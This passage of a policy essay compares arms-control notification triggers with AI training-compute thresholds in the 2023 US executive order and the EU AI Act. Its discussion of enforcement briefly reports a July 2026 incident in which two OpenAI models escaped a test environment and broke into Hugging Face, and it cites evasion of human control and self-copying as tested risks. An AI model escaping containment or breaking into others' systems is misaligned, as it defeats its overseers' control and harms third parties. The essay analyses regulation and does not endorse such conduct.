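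Iraq's cover story failed because animal feed and hospital tests could not explain the amounts. The vaccine form includes no comparable figures, only each plant's name, its location and the diseases its vaccines prevent. If a government reported that a plant had enough fermenters to make 50 times the doses the country needed, other countries would have good reason to ask questions. Even with good figures, though, a government could hide a small weapons programme within the normal output of a large vaccine plant.

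In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues call the forms a promising tool, but find that low participation, doubts about accuracy, little analysis and restricted access have limited their value. The head of the support unit told the Geneva talks that the forms are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", and that they were not designed to assess compliance.

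There is still a decent case for filling in the forms. A government that reports a new high-security laboratory can prevent some of the suspicion that would arise if a foreign satellite found it first. The American projects of 2001 would probably have caused less alarm if Washington had listed them. Preparing the forms also makes a government find out what its own laboratories are doing, which many governments cannot easily do. Officials told the support unit that they often had no legal power to demand the information from other agencies.

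False declarations can also be useful later. When a defector or an inspector describes a laboratory, other governments can compare the account with the responsible state's past declarations and ask about specific omissions. This requires evidence from another source, so declarations are better at helping honest governments reassure one another than at catching dishonest ones.

Members tried to negotiate a binding system of declarations and visits in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A new working group has been discussing verification since 2023. Switzerland has suggested making some of the forms legally binding declarations. Russia wants a new form on military laboratories that countries run abroad. Its demand follows its accusations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The United States rejects those accusations.

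CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had provisionally agreed on about 90 percent of a draft text by August, but that Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. The group works by consensus, so a single member can block the result. Its last scheduled meeting runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

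## Why arms control asks for activities

The main arms control duties compare as follows on the five questions that any trigger raises.

| Duty | What starts it | Who knows first | Can outsiders see it? | Does it have a date? | Does notice precede the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launches (1988) | A planned launch | The armed forces | Yes | Yes | Yes, by a day |
| Military exercises (Vienna Document) | Planned troops or heavy weapons above a threshold | The general staff | The troops, but not who commands them | Yes | Usually by 42 days, but not for surprise drills |
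| Nuclear tests (1990) | A planned yield above 35 kilotons | The weapons laboratory | The explosion, but not its exact size | Yes | Before the test, but after the design work |
| New missile types (START I) | A prototype leaving the factory, then certain flights | The manufacturer | Flights, but rarely prototypes | Yes | Before deployment |
| Enrichment plants (modified Code 3.1) | A decision to build | A few officials | No | Open to dispute | By years, if the country is honest |
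| Nuclear research (Additional Protocol) | Work during the past year | The laboratory | Rarely | Only by year | Often not |
| Chemical arsenals | Joining the treaty | The government | Joining, but often not the weapons | Yes | No, the weapons already exist |
| Biological laboratories and vaccine plants | A yearly deadline | The laboratory | Rarely | Yes | No |

Launch notices have a favourable answer in every column, and Washington and Moscow have kept sending them for 38 years. The biological forms do badly in most columns, yet they too mainly cover laboratories, programmes and plants rather than what scientists there have learned to do. Negotiators must have had reasons for choosing activities beyond the fact that outsiders can see some of them.

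### Visibility, dates and self-knowledge

Governments trust a promise without inspectors when they expect to see any violation. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited large warships and had no inspections. Shipyards built these ships in the open over several years, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) quotes the British Admiralty's view that it would soon hear of any new battleship from one source or another. The same governments discussed limits on aircraft and armies but agreed on none, partly because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers.

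The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water does not mention verification. Gallagher (2002) explains in *Verification and advanced co-operative security* that the superpowers' own monitoring systems would provide the evidence.

Activities probably became the trigger for notification more because they can be scheduled than because they can be observed. A government can give a day's notice of a launch because it sets the date, but it cannot decide in advance that the launch will succeed. Any duty to give advance notice must therefore be based on a plan or a forecast, such as the planned yield of a nuclear test.

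A trigger can have a clear date without being an activity, though. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state by an achievement, a nuclear explosion before 1967, which anyone can date. Deciding to build something is an activity, but the date of a decision can be disputed. Iran and the IAEA could not agree on when Iran had decided to build the plant at Fordow.

A government that had to report a new capability would have to judge its own forces, and the people best placed to advise it might not be candid. During US-Soviet negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, Soviet political leaders came to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, according to Coe and Vaynman. The same generals would have written any report on what Soviet missiles could do.

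Still, governments have agreed to report some estimates of their own abilities, using numbers on an agreed scale. START I required each side to calculate how much a new missile could carry, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires an estimate of how much certain plants could produce. Governments have difficulty judging their own abilities, which is a good reason to avoid a trigger like "the weapon works", but a weaker reason to avoid every trigger based on an achievement.

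### Notices that accuse nobody

Launch and exercise notices exist largely to stop other countries from mistaking a routine event for an attack. A duty to notify only when a country achieves a new capability would not serve this purpose, because launching a missile of a type that has flown a hundred times can cause a false alarm as easily as launching a new one.

Nuclear safeguards need a different explanation, since nobody mistakes a fuel factory for an attack. It matters more there that the same duty falls on innocent and guilty countries alike. A country that only wants electricity has to account for its uranium just as a country that secretly wants a bomb does, so neither admits anything by reporting. A duty to announce progress toward a bomb would apply only to guilty countries, which would be the least likely to comply.

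Gallagher argues that verification can reassure participants as well as catch cheats. If most participants intend to comply, they have reason to exchange detailed information as long as they trust one another to handle it properly. Routine notices are well suited to reassurance, but they also give a cheating government an easy way to look innocent. The Soviet Union used them this way when it listed Biopreparat institutes as peaceful laboratories. Equal treatment helps explain why governments accept these duties, but it does not ensure that their declarations are true.

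### The risk of revealing too much

Coe and Vaynman ask why two rivals rarely agree to build fewer weapons, even though weapons are expensive and both sides could usually gain from such a deal. Fear of secret cheating is only part of the answer, because a country can prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect.

Their model has two countries, A and B. B can secretly try to build a new weapon at a cost of *k*, with a chance *λ* of succeeding in any one period. A always learns of a success, and detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability *τ*. If A finds out, the deal ends and B loses the benefits. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a deal can hold only if:

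(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *S* is what the two countries together save by keeping the deal, and *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than under the punishment for cheating. If *S* is 10, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and *λ* is 0.1, A has to detect at least a third of the unsuccessful attempts. If *G* rises to 100, A has to detect about 89 percent of them.

B can raise *τ* by admitting inspectors, but inspectors who search a military base for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. If they learned only whether B was cheating, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapon. Beyond some level of openness, though, A would gain more by exploiting what they learn than by keeping the deal. An agreement is therefore possible only if the least openness that would satisfy A is still safe for B.

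Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three very different settings. In one, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The Iraqi office that concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Saddam still had weapons to hide.

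In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspections might reveal how far some stocks of war material had fallen, a weakness that Britain could accept only while other countries did not know about it. British ministers also feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

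Coe and Vaynman did not study what should trigger a notice, but their reasoning about inspections also applies to notices. A launch notice reveals little about how good a missile is. If every new capability required a notice, the leading country would have to show its rivals what they had to match, and a country that sent no notices would reveal that it had fallen behind. Under an activity trigger, a country that sends no notices usually reveals only that it has nothing scheduled.

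The three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows that the trade-off arose in some very costly arms races, but not how often it prevented an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that everyone immediately learns when B has a new weapon, because B wants to use it as leverage. If that were always true, achievement triggers would be unnecessary. North Korea's announcement in 2005 fits the assumption, but South Africa built six nuclear bombs and kept them secret. Other research that Coe and Vaynman cite shows that a country may hide its strength, even at the risk of war, because an opponent who knew about it could prepare countermeasures. In practice, a duty to announce new capabilities would mostly affect countries that had decided to keep them secret.

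Some countries may also prefer to leave others guessing. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. In 1963 American officials wanted their scientists to visit its Dimona reactor regularly and see the whole site. According to a memo in Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, Israel would accept only controls much weaker than the IAEA's minimum. That position would suit a policy of ambiguity, but it would also suit a government that simply wanted to hide a bomb programme.

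Ambiguity probably matters for Israel, but it is a weak explanation for the general pattern. Iraq used to be the standard example of ambiguity, because many people believed that Saddam kept up doubts about his weapons to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman cite work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for this theory and a lot against it.

### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

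Inspections are riskier for some weapons than for others. Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe attribute much of this difference to two features of the technology. The first is how *distinguishable* a weapon is from similar civilian technology, which affects how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how far the technology is *integrated* into the armed forces and the economy, which affects what else inspectors might learn. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies this research to AI.

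| | Narrow range of uses | Used throughout the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish from civilian technology** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few technical obstacles to limits | Warships: limits that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, modern biotechnology, satellites since about 1970: almost no limits |

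Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies into groups, and some technologies changed groups over time. Among technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used, they found only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

A technology can become easier to control, as long-range missiles did. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on these missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

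Coe and Vaynman attribute the same success to better spy satellites. Both changes probably helped. When both kinds of rocket used the same launch pad, a sharper photograph would not have revealed the pad's purpose. But the Americans still needed satellites to find the silos.

Satellites became harder to control because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets wanted it to cover the US space shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian. Those talks failed, as did talks in the 1980s.

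These two properties also help explain why nuclear safeguards cover uranium and not bomb design. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, while turning the material into a weapon is quick, small-scale work that could take place at many military bases and looks much like testing ordinary explosives. Inspectors would need far more access to military secrets to check for it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran likewise provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

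Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be widely used and its military uses to be hard to distinguish from civilian ones. They suggest that states try to regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done. By behaviour they mean how states use a technology and the effects of that use. A notice of a training run would instead cover the technology's development, so their suggestion supports activity triggers less than it may seem to.

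### Three inspections or seven

Even when a rule defines an event clearly, governments have to decide how much proof they need. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. It asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three.

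Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The Eisenhower administration had insisted that any quota be based on scientific facts and detection capabilities. But the American figure fell to ten and then to seven during the negotiations, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. Better detection may have justified some of the reduction, but it did not establish a number that both governments had to accept.

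The two sides even disagreed about what the Americans had offered. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes two conversations that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets apparently thought Dean would accept two to four inspections a year, and in December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted this "offer". Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten.

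Kennedy (1963) replied to Khrushchev that inspections were essential, and "not just because of the concern of our Congress", so domestic politics was evidently part of the reason. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The treaty their governments signed the next month left underground tests legal, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990), the American political scientist Nancy Gallagher finds that governments agree on verification when the key players at home and abroad want an agreement and think workable checks will not cost too much. Players who do not want an agreement can make the real technical difficulties worse. In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (Gallagher, 2019), she adds that opponents often use technical claims that nobody can disprove to justify political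 objections. For example, an opponent can always imagine a test too small or too well hidden for seismographs to detect.

Governments can use verification tactically without opposing an agreement. In 1962 Britain proposed a test ban with fewer inspections than the American plan. Kennedy was fairly sure the Soviets would reject any inspections, so he considered supporting the British plan and letting Moscow take the blame. The Soviets did reject the British plan.

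Coe and Vaynman think this kind of account overstates the role of domestic politics, because hawks can block agreements only when the checks that would satisfy them would be too dangerous for the other side. Khrushchev did say that more than three inspections a year would amount to spying. But the difference between three visits and seven seems too small to determine whether inspections would be safe for the Soviet Union or would protect the United States. Fear of spying therefore explains Moscow's resistance to inspections better than it explains the argument over their number.

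Setting an activity trigger also takes political judgment. Negotiators bargained over the thresholds of 13,000 troops and 150 kilotons much as they did over three or seven inspections. But once they have agreed on a number of troops, a staff officer can usually apply it without asking what makes an exercise dangerous. A vague achievement trigger would require a new judgment each time a weapon improved, and the government making that judgment would often prefer to say nothing. The long quarrel over Soviet test yields shows how difficult such judgments can be even when the limit is a single number.

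### What the exceptions have in common

The exceptions mostly concern physical things: the load a missile carried on a test flight, a new type of weapon on display, the purity of uranium, or a chemical arsenal that inspectors can count. None of them requires a government to announce that its scientists have worked out how to do something. Even the Additional Protocol, which covers research that uses no nuclear material, does not require states to report a project's findings.

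Older treaties also did not restrict knowledge. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, discusses European agreements from 1868 to 1936 on exploding bullets, poison gas, aircraft, submarines and warships. These agreements limited which weapons militaries could build or how they could use them, but none tried to stop the spread of the underlying science and technology, such as chemistry or the internal combustion engine.

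A government can destroy a weapon in front of inspectors, but it can't destroy what its engineers know. In the late 1990s, Iraq no longer had its banned weapons, but it still had people who could restart the programmes. If Iraq had declared that knowledge, inspectors could not have counted it and Iraq could not have given it up.

A rule based on physical objects can still fail if it names the wrong one. Before the First World War, European governments banned poison gas only when it came from projectiles. At Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters instead, killing soldiers with a weapon the rule was meant to prohibit.

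Most of the exceptions also worked because the capability left evidence that others could examine, such as flight data or a sample of uranium. An achievement trigger can work under these conditions, but they are uncommon, and secret laboratory work rarely meets them.

### Would other treaties show the same pattern?

Well-known treaties could be misleading examples. Many of them involve nuclear weapons, and many are agreements between Washington and Moscow, which had satellites and decades of practice negotiating with each other. Smaller countries might have preferred different triggers.

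Schwab set out to compare triggers more systematically. Her sample covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons agreements since 1963 that the United States, Russia or China signed. These criteria exclude two clear examples of activity triggers: the Vienna Document, which covers conventional forces, and the missile-test agreement between India and Pakistan. A count based on her sample also could not show whether smaller countries choose different triggers.

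Vaynman and Volpe's collection is broader and includes failed negotiations, so it is less likely to be biased towards rules that succeeded. But they classify technologies, limits and monitoring, and do not classify what triggers a duty to notify. Their results support the view that some capabilities are hard to check, but do not show how often negotiators chose an activity as the trigger.

Any count would also depend on whether it was based on what triggers the notices or what they contain. Governments have fairly often disclosed capabilities when another event required it, such as joining the chemical treaty or shipping a missile prototype.

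Signed treaties are also poor evidence of what negotiators refused. A record of one side proposing notice of every new capability and the other rejecting it for fear of exposure would be more useful for judging these explanations than another signed treaty with an activity trigger.

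## Training compute as the trigger: the 2023 US order and the EU AI Act

The United States in 2023 and the European Union in 2024 both wrote reporting rules because they worried about what AI models might be able to do. Like most arms control negotiators, they made the duty to report depend on an activity, in this case a training run above a certain size. The American rule lasted less than 15 months. The European one still applies, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break it.

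### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), usually known as Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", a class it defined largely by capability. These models had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to perform that well. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and use of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against misuse still belonged to the class.

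A developer cannot apply that definition to a model it has not yet trained. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, and it supplied provisional ones. These covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order does not explain the difference, but biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots, and a specialised model might help design a pathogen without being good at anything else.

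Companies had to report three kinds of information:

- any ongoing or planned training, and how they protected it against theft and sabotage
- who owned and held the finished weights, and how they protected those
- the results of safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, exploit software flaws or copy itself

The trigger was an activity, but the reports would eventually contain evidence of capability. Because companies had to report "on an ongoing basis", a company planning a training run would report test results later, once it had tested the model. The government could get early notice of the training, and nobody had to decide when the model became dangerous.

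The order also required owners to report large computing clusters, with their location and total computing power. The provisional threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre. At full speed, such a cluster could reach the biological threshold in less than 17 minutes. Officials could have compared the declared training runs with a list of these clusters, at least for the larger models. But the biological threshold was so low that a company could have reached it on far smaller machines that nobody had to report.

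Another provision required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. The reports would have come from the cloud companies, which have less reason than developers to keep a training run secret.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reporting. Each quarter, companies would have notified the bureau of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months, and then answered its questions. Companies would have reported most large runs before they started, but not necessarily those arranged quickly. If a company decided in May to train a model from 10 June to 5 July, it might not have had to report the run until after the quarter ended, when training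 was finished or almost finished.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finalized its rule. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, identifies Grok 3 as the first model in the group's database above 10²⁶ operations. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and must have planned the training run while the order was in force, so the duty may have applied to it. But by public estimates, no company released a model above the main threshold before the order was revoked, so there is little evidence of how well the rule would have worked. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 uses a capability benchmark instead.

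### A legal test of capability that depends on a training run

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", such as testing the models for dangers and protecting them against theft. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities.

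The European Commission's *Article 52*, as it stood in July 2026, requires a company whose model meets the capability condition to notify the Commission without delay. The company must do so within two weeks of the day the model meets the condition or the day "it becomes known that it will be met".

Read literally, Article 52 contains an achievement trigger, because it requires notice when a model has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret it more narrowly. Until the Commission adopts other benchmarks, they list only two events that require notice: passing 10²⁵ training operations, and making a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

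Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model as good as the best on the market. The model has high-impact capabilities under the definition in Article 51, so the company must meet all the extra safety duties. The wording of Article 52 also requires the company to notify the Commission, but the guidelines do not. Although the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter, the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

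The two parts of Article 51 can also diverge. The Commission expects the level of ability that counts as "most advanced" to rise as models improve, but the figure of 10²⁵ stays the same until the Commission changes it.

### Counting two weeks from the plan or from the crossing

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

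training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

By the first formula, training a model with 300 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads) would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 40 percent of that speed, the chips together would perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The planned run would take about 26 days and pass 10²⁵ operations after about 14.5 days.

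| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The company settles its plan | 1 March |
| Notice due, counted from the plan | 15 March |
| Training begins | 1 April |
| The total passes 10²⁵ operations | 15 April |
| Training ends | 27 April |
| Notice due, counted from the crossing | 29 April |

The notice could lawfully arrive two days after training had finished if the deadline were counted from when the model crossed the compute threshold, but it would arrive more than two weeks before training began if the deadline were counted from when the training was planned.

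The Act was written with the earlier date in mind. *Recital 112*, an explanatory passage that precedes the articles (cited here from the law firm Mishcon's copy), notes that companies set aside computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. The guidelines therefore tell companies to estimate the total before the main pre-training run and to notify within two weeks if the estimate is above 10²⁵. If it is below, they must keep monitoring the total.

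The recital places particular emphasis on developers who plan to publish a model's weights. Once others have copied the weights, the developer cannot take them back or add protections to every copy. In the example, a company that published its weights on 28 April would have done so a day before its notice was due, if the deadline were counted from the day it crossed the compute threshold.

Advance notice still depends on when a company settles its plan. If the company in the example did so on 25 March, its notice would be due on 8 April, a week into training. Outsiders cannot easily date a decision, as the dispute over Fordow showed. But a company that reserves 20,000 chips for a month usually has contracts, budgets and schedules that the Commission could ask to see.

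The notice can be short. Under the guidelines, it should include the estimated compute to two significant figures, here 1.8 × 10²⁵, and an explanation of how the company arrived at it. A company that accepts the classification does not have to predict the model's capabilities in this notice.

### Rebuttal and designation

A company that disputes the classification has to provide more information to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. It would usually argue that the model will not match the most advanced ones, and the European Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results to support this. A developer of a very large model for a narrow scientific purpose might succeed this way. Safeguards are not a valid argument, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model with good safeguards still needs them.

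The burden of proof is on the company, and its extra duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end on the day the company hears of the decision. The company must notify again if the facts change substantially, for example if a new round of training makes the model much better than forecast.

The Commission can also put a model into the class on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers criteria including the number of parameters, benchmark results and how many businesses use the model. After six months, a company can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class while protecting trade secrets.

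Rebuttal therefore corrects the threshold when it covers too many models, and designation corrects it when it covers too few. Designation is harder to use because the Commission must first find evidence that the company may not have volunteered. In a rebuttal, the company, which knows the model best, brings the evidence to the Commission.

These rules apply to companies that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A laboratory that trains a powerful model and uses it only for its own research may not have to notify anyone. The 1963 test ban was stronger in this respect because it applied regardless of what a country planned to do with the bombs it tested.

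### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and fine the company, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher limit applies, so the Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million for failing to notify.

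These are stronger powers than the biological weapons treaty's support unit has ever had, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A team of that size can check whether a company has correctly multiplied its number of chips by its training time, but it would find it much harder to decide whether dozens of models match the state of the art.

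An incident in July 2026 showed how little the Commission might learn from a notice about training. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Commission could have learned from an Article 52 notice how many operations OpenAI had used to train the models, but it would not have learned that they could break into another company's systems.

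### Capable models below 10²⁶

Until recently, outsiders could only estimate how much compute the leading companies used. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that most of the company's 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier, had stayed below 10²⁶. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

Executive Order 14110 would not have covered most of those models, even if it had still been in force with its provisional threshold. The problem persists because California's AI safety law of 2025 also uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model.

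*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the totals include post-training, so the low figure does not come from leaving out the later stages of training. But "most" allows exceptions, and another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, points out in reply that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶. He thinks methods developed since then might cut that to a third, in which case a developer would still need about 10²⁶ to match it.

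Anthropic has said that many of its models used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations, but not whether any used less than 10²⁵. This disclosure is weaker evidence against the European threshold than against the American one, because a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations would be well below the American threshold but at four times the European one.

It also shows that this kind of declaration is hard to check from outside. Satellites can photograph a data centre, and analysts can estimate how much electricity it uses, but neither method shows how much of its computing went into one model. If specialists consistently overestimated Anthropic's training compute, they might also miss a company that declared too little. The Commission would need the company's own records, much as nuclear inspectors need an operator's accounts.

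### A fixed threshold while training becomes more efficient

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, through better data, better model designs and better training methods. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. If a certain ability takes *C* operations today, then after *t* years it takes:

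*C* ÷ 6ᵗ

| Years from now | Operations needed for an ability that takes 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At this rate, an ability that now takes ten times the European threshold would slip below it in about 15 months.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Sixfold yearly gains since then would compound to a factor of about 67 by December 2026, so a model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations today could match one that would have taken nearly 7 × 10²⁶ in 2024. The sixfold rate is an average based on benchmark scores, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability might fall more slowly. But even a threefold yearly gain would have multiplied the effect of each operation by about 13.

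The European Commission could lower the threshold to keep up. At the sixfold rate, it would have to set the threshold at about 1.5 × 10²³ operations to catch the same level of ability as in August 2024. That is barely above the 10²³ it uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ by May 2025, so almost every serious developer would have to send notices.

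There is also pressure to raise the threshold, because companies have been spending more on training and a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its cautious scenario, in which investment levels off, gave 61 by 2030, and its most aggressive one gave 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the lower European threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028.

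Kaplan's disclosure is a reason for some caution about these forecasts, which extrapolate from public estimates of training compute. If those estimates are too high for other companies as well as Anthropic, the real counts will be lower. But Epoch AI's totals could also be too low, because it leaves out models the public never hears about and counts a base model and its later versions as one.

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. A rule that covers only models within a factor of ten of that run catches a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would suit a regulator with 36 staff. But a developer would have to know the size of its rivals' runs to tell whether it owed a notice, and a model that was dangerous in 2026 would drop out of the rule a few years later even though it was no safer.

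Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the rule's purpose. It should rise as training runs grow if regulators want to watch the leading companies, but fall if they want to know whenever anyone can build a model with a particular dangerous ability, as less compute is needed to train one. The AI Act defines its capability condition relative to the most advanced models, which supports a rising threshold. A government worried about biological weapons would have more reason to lower it.

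On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed US federal safety threshold of 10²⁵ operations. He said it was about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ associated with leading models and could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Four days later, Kaplan's figures made that gap look much smaller for most of Anthropic's models. Sacks still has a point about cost, since a small developer may have no compliance staff. But a short notice with one number in it is a light burden, and most of the expense comes from the safety duties attached to the threshold.

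### Post-training and computation at use

Under the EU's notification rule, the European Commission treats everything a company does to a model after large-scale pre-training starts, including after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training and does not have to notify. If it later plans another 3 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, the total will be 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, and it has two weeks to notify. A company therefore cannot stay under the threshold by dividing one model's training into stages, which is what NATO governments accused Russia of doing with its military exercises.

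The guidelines generally treat another company that modifies the model as a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, another company could use 9 × 10²⁴ to improve it without having to give notice.

Even a complete count of training compute can understate the effect of post-training, because an operation there may add far more ability than one in pre-training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures from Kaplan's article for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical pre-training loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many ability tests. Large-scale reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any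 of them but scored only 137. Loss is not the same as compute, but a regulator who looked only at pre-training would have picked out GPT-4.5 as the model to worry about, though o3 was more capable.

Computation used to run a model doesn't count toward the training threshold, so it doesn't bring the model any closer to a duty to notify. Yet many models now do better when they work through a problem at length or make many attempts and keep the best. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter to produce each token. With 200 billion parameters in use, a thousand attempts of 100,000 tokens each would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 1/250,000 of the European threshold. Those attempts might solve a problem that the model nearly always fails on the first try, such as finding a way into a well-defended network.

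Lowering the training threshold would not solve this, because the ability depends partly on how much the user is willing to spend, and the developer does not know that when it plans the training run.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these limits. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argue that regulators should use training compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use evaluations and other evidence to decide what precautions each one needs. A developer can easily calculate training compute before training starts, when the risk of a large model is hard to estimate in any other way. The Commission similarly calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one at present.

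This is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models. A company that files an unnecessary notice has to do some paperwork, and it can contest the classification. Training compute also ranks some models in the wrong order, but this matters little as long as all the dangerous ones are above the threshold.

It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the threshold misses dangerous models, because later scrutiny can clear harmless models that the threshold caught but cannot examine models that it missed. For models below 10²⁵ operations, the EU relies on designation by the Commission, which can act only once a journalist, a scientist, a whistleblower or the company itself has drawn its attention to the model.

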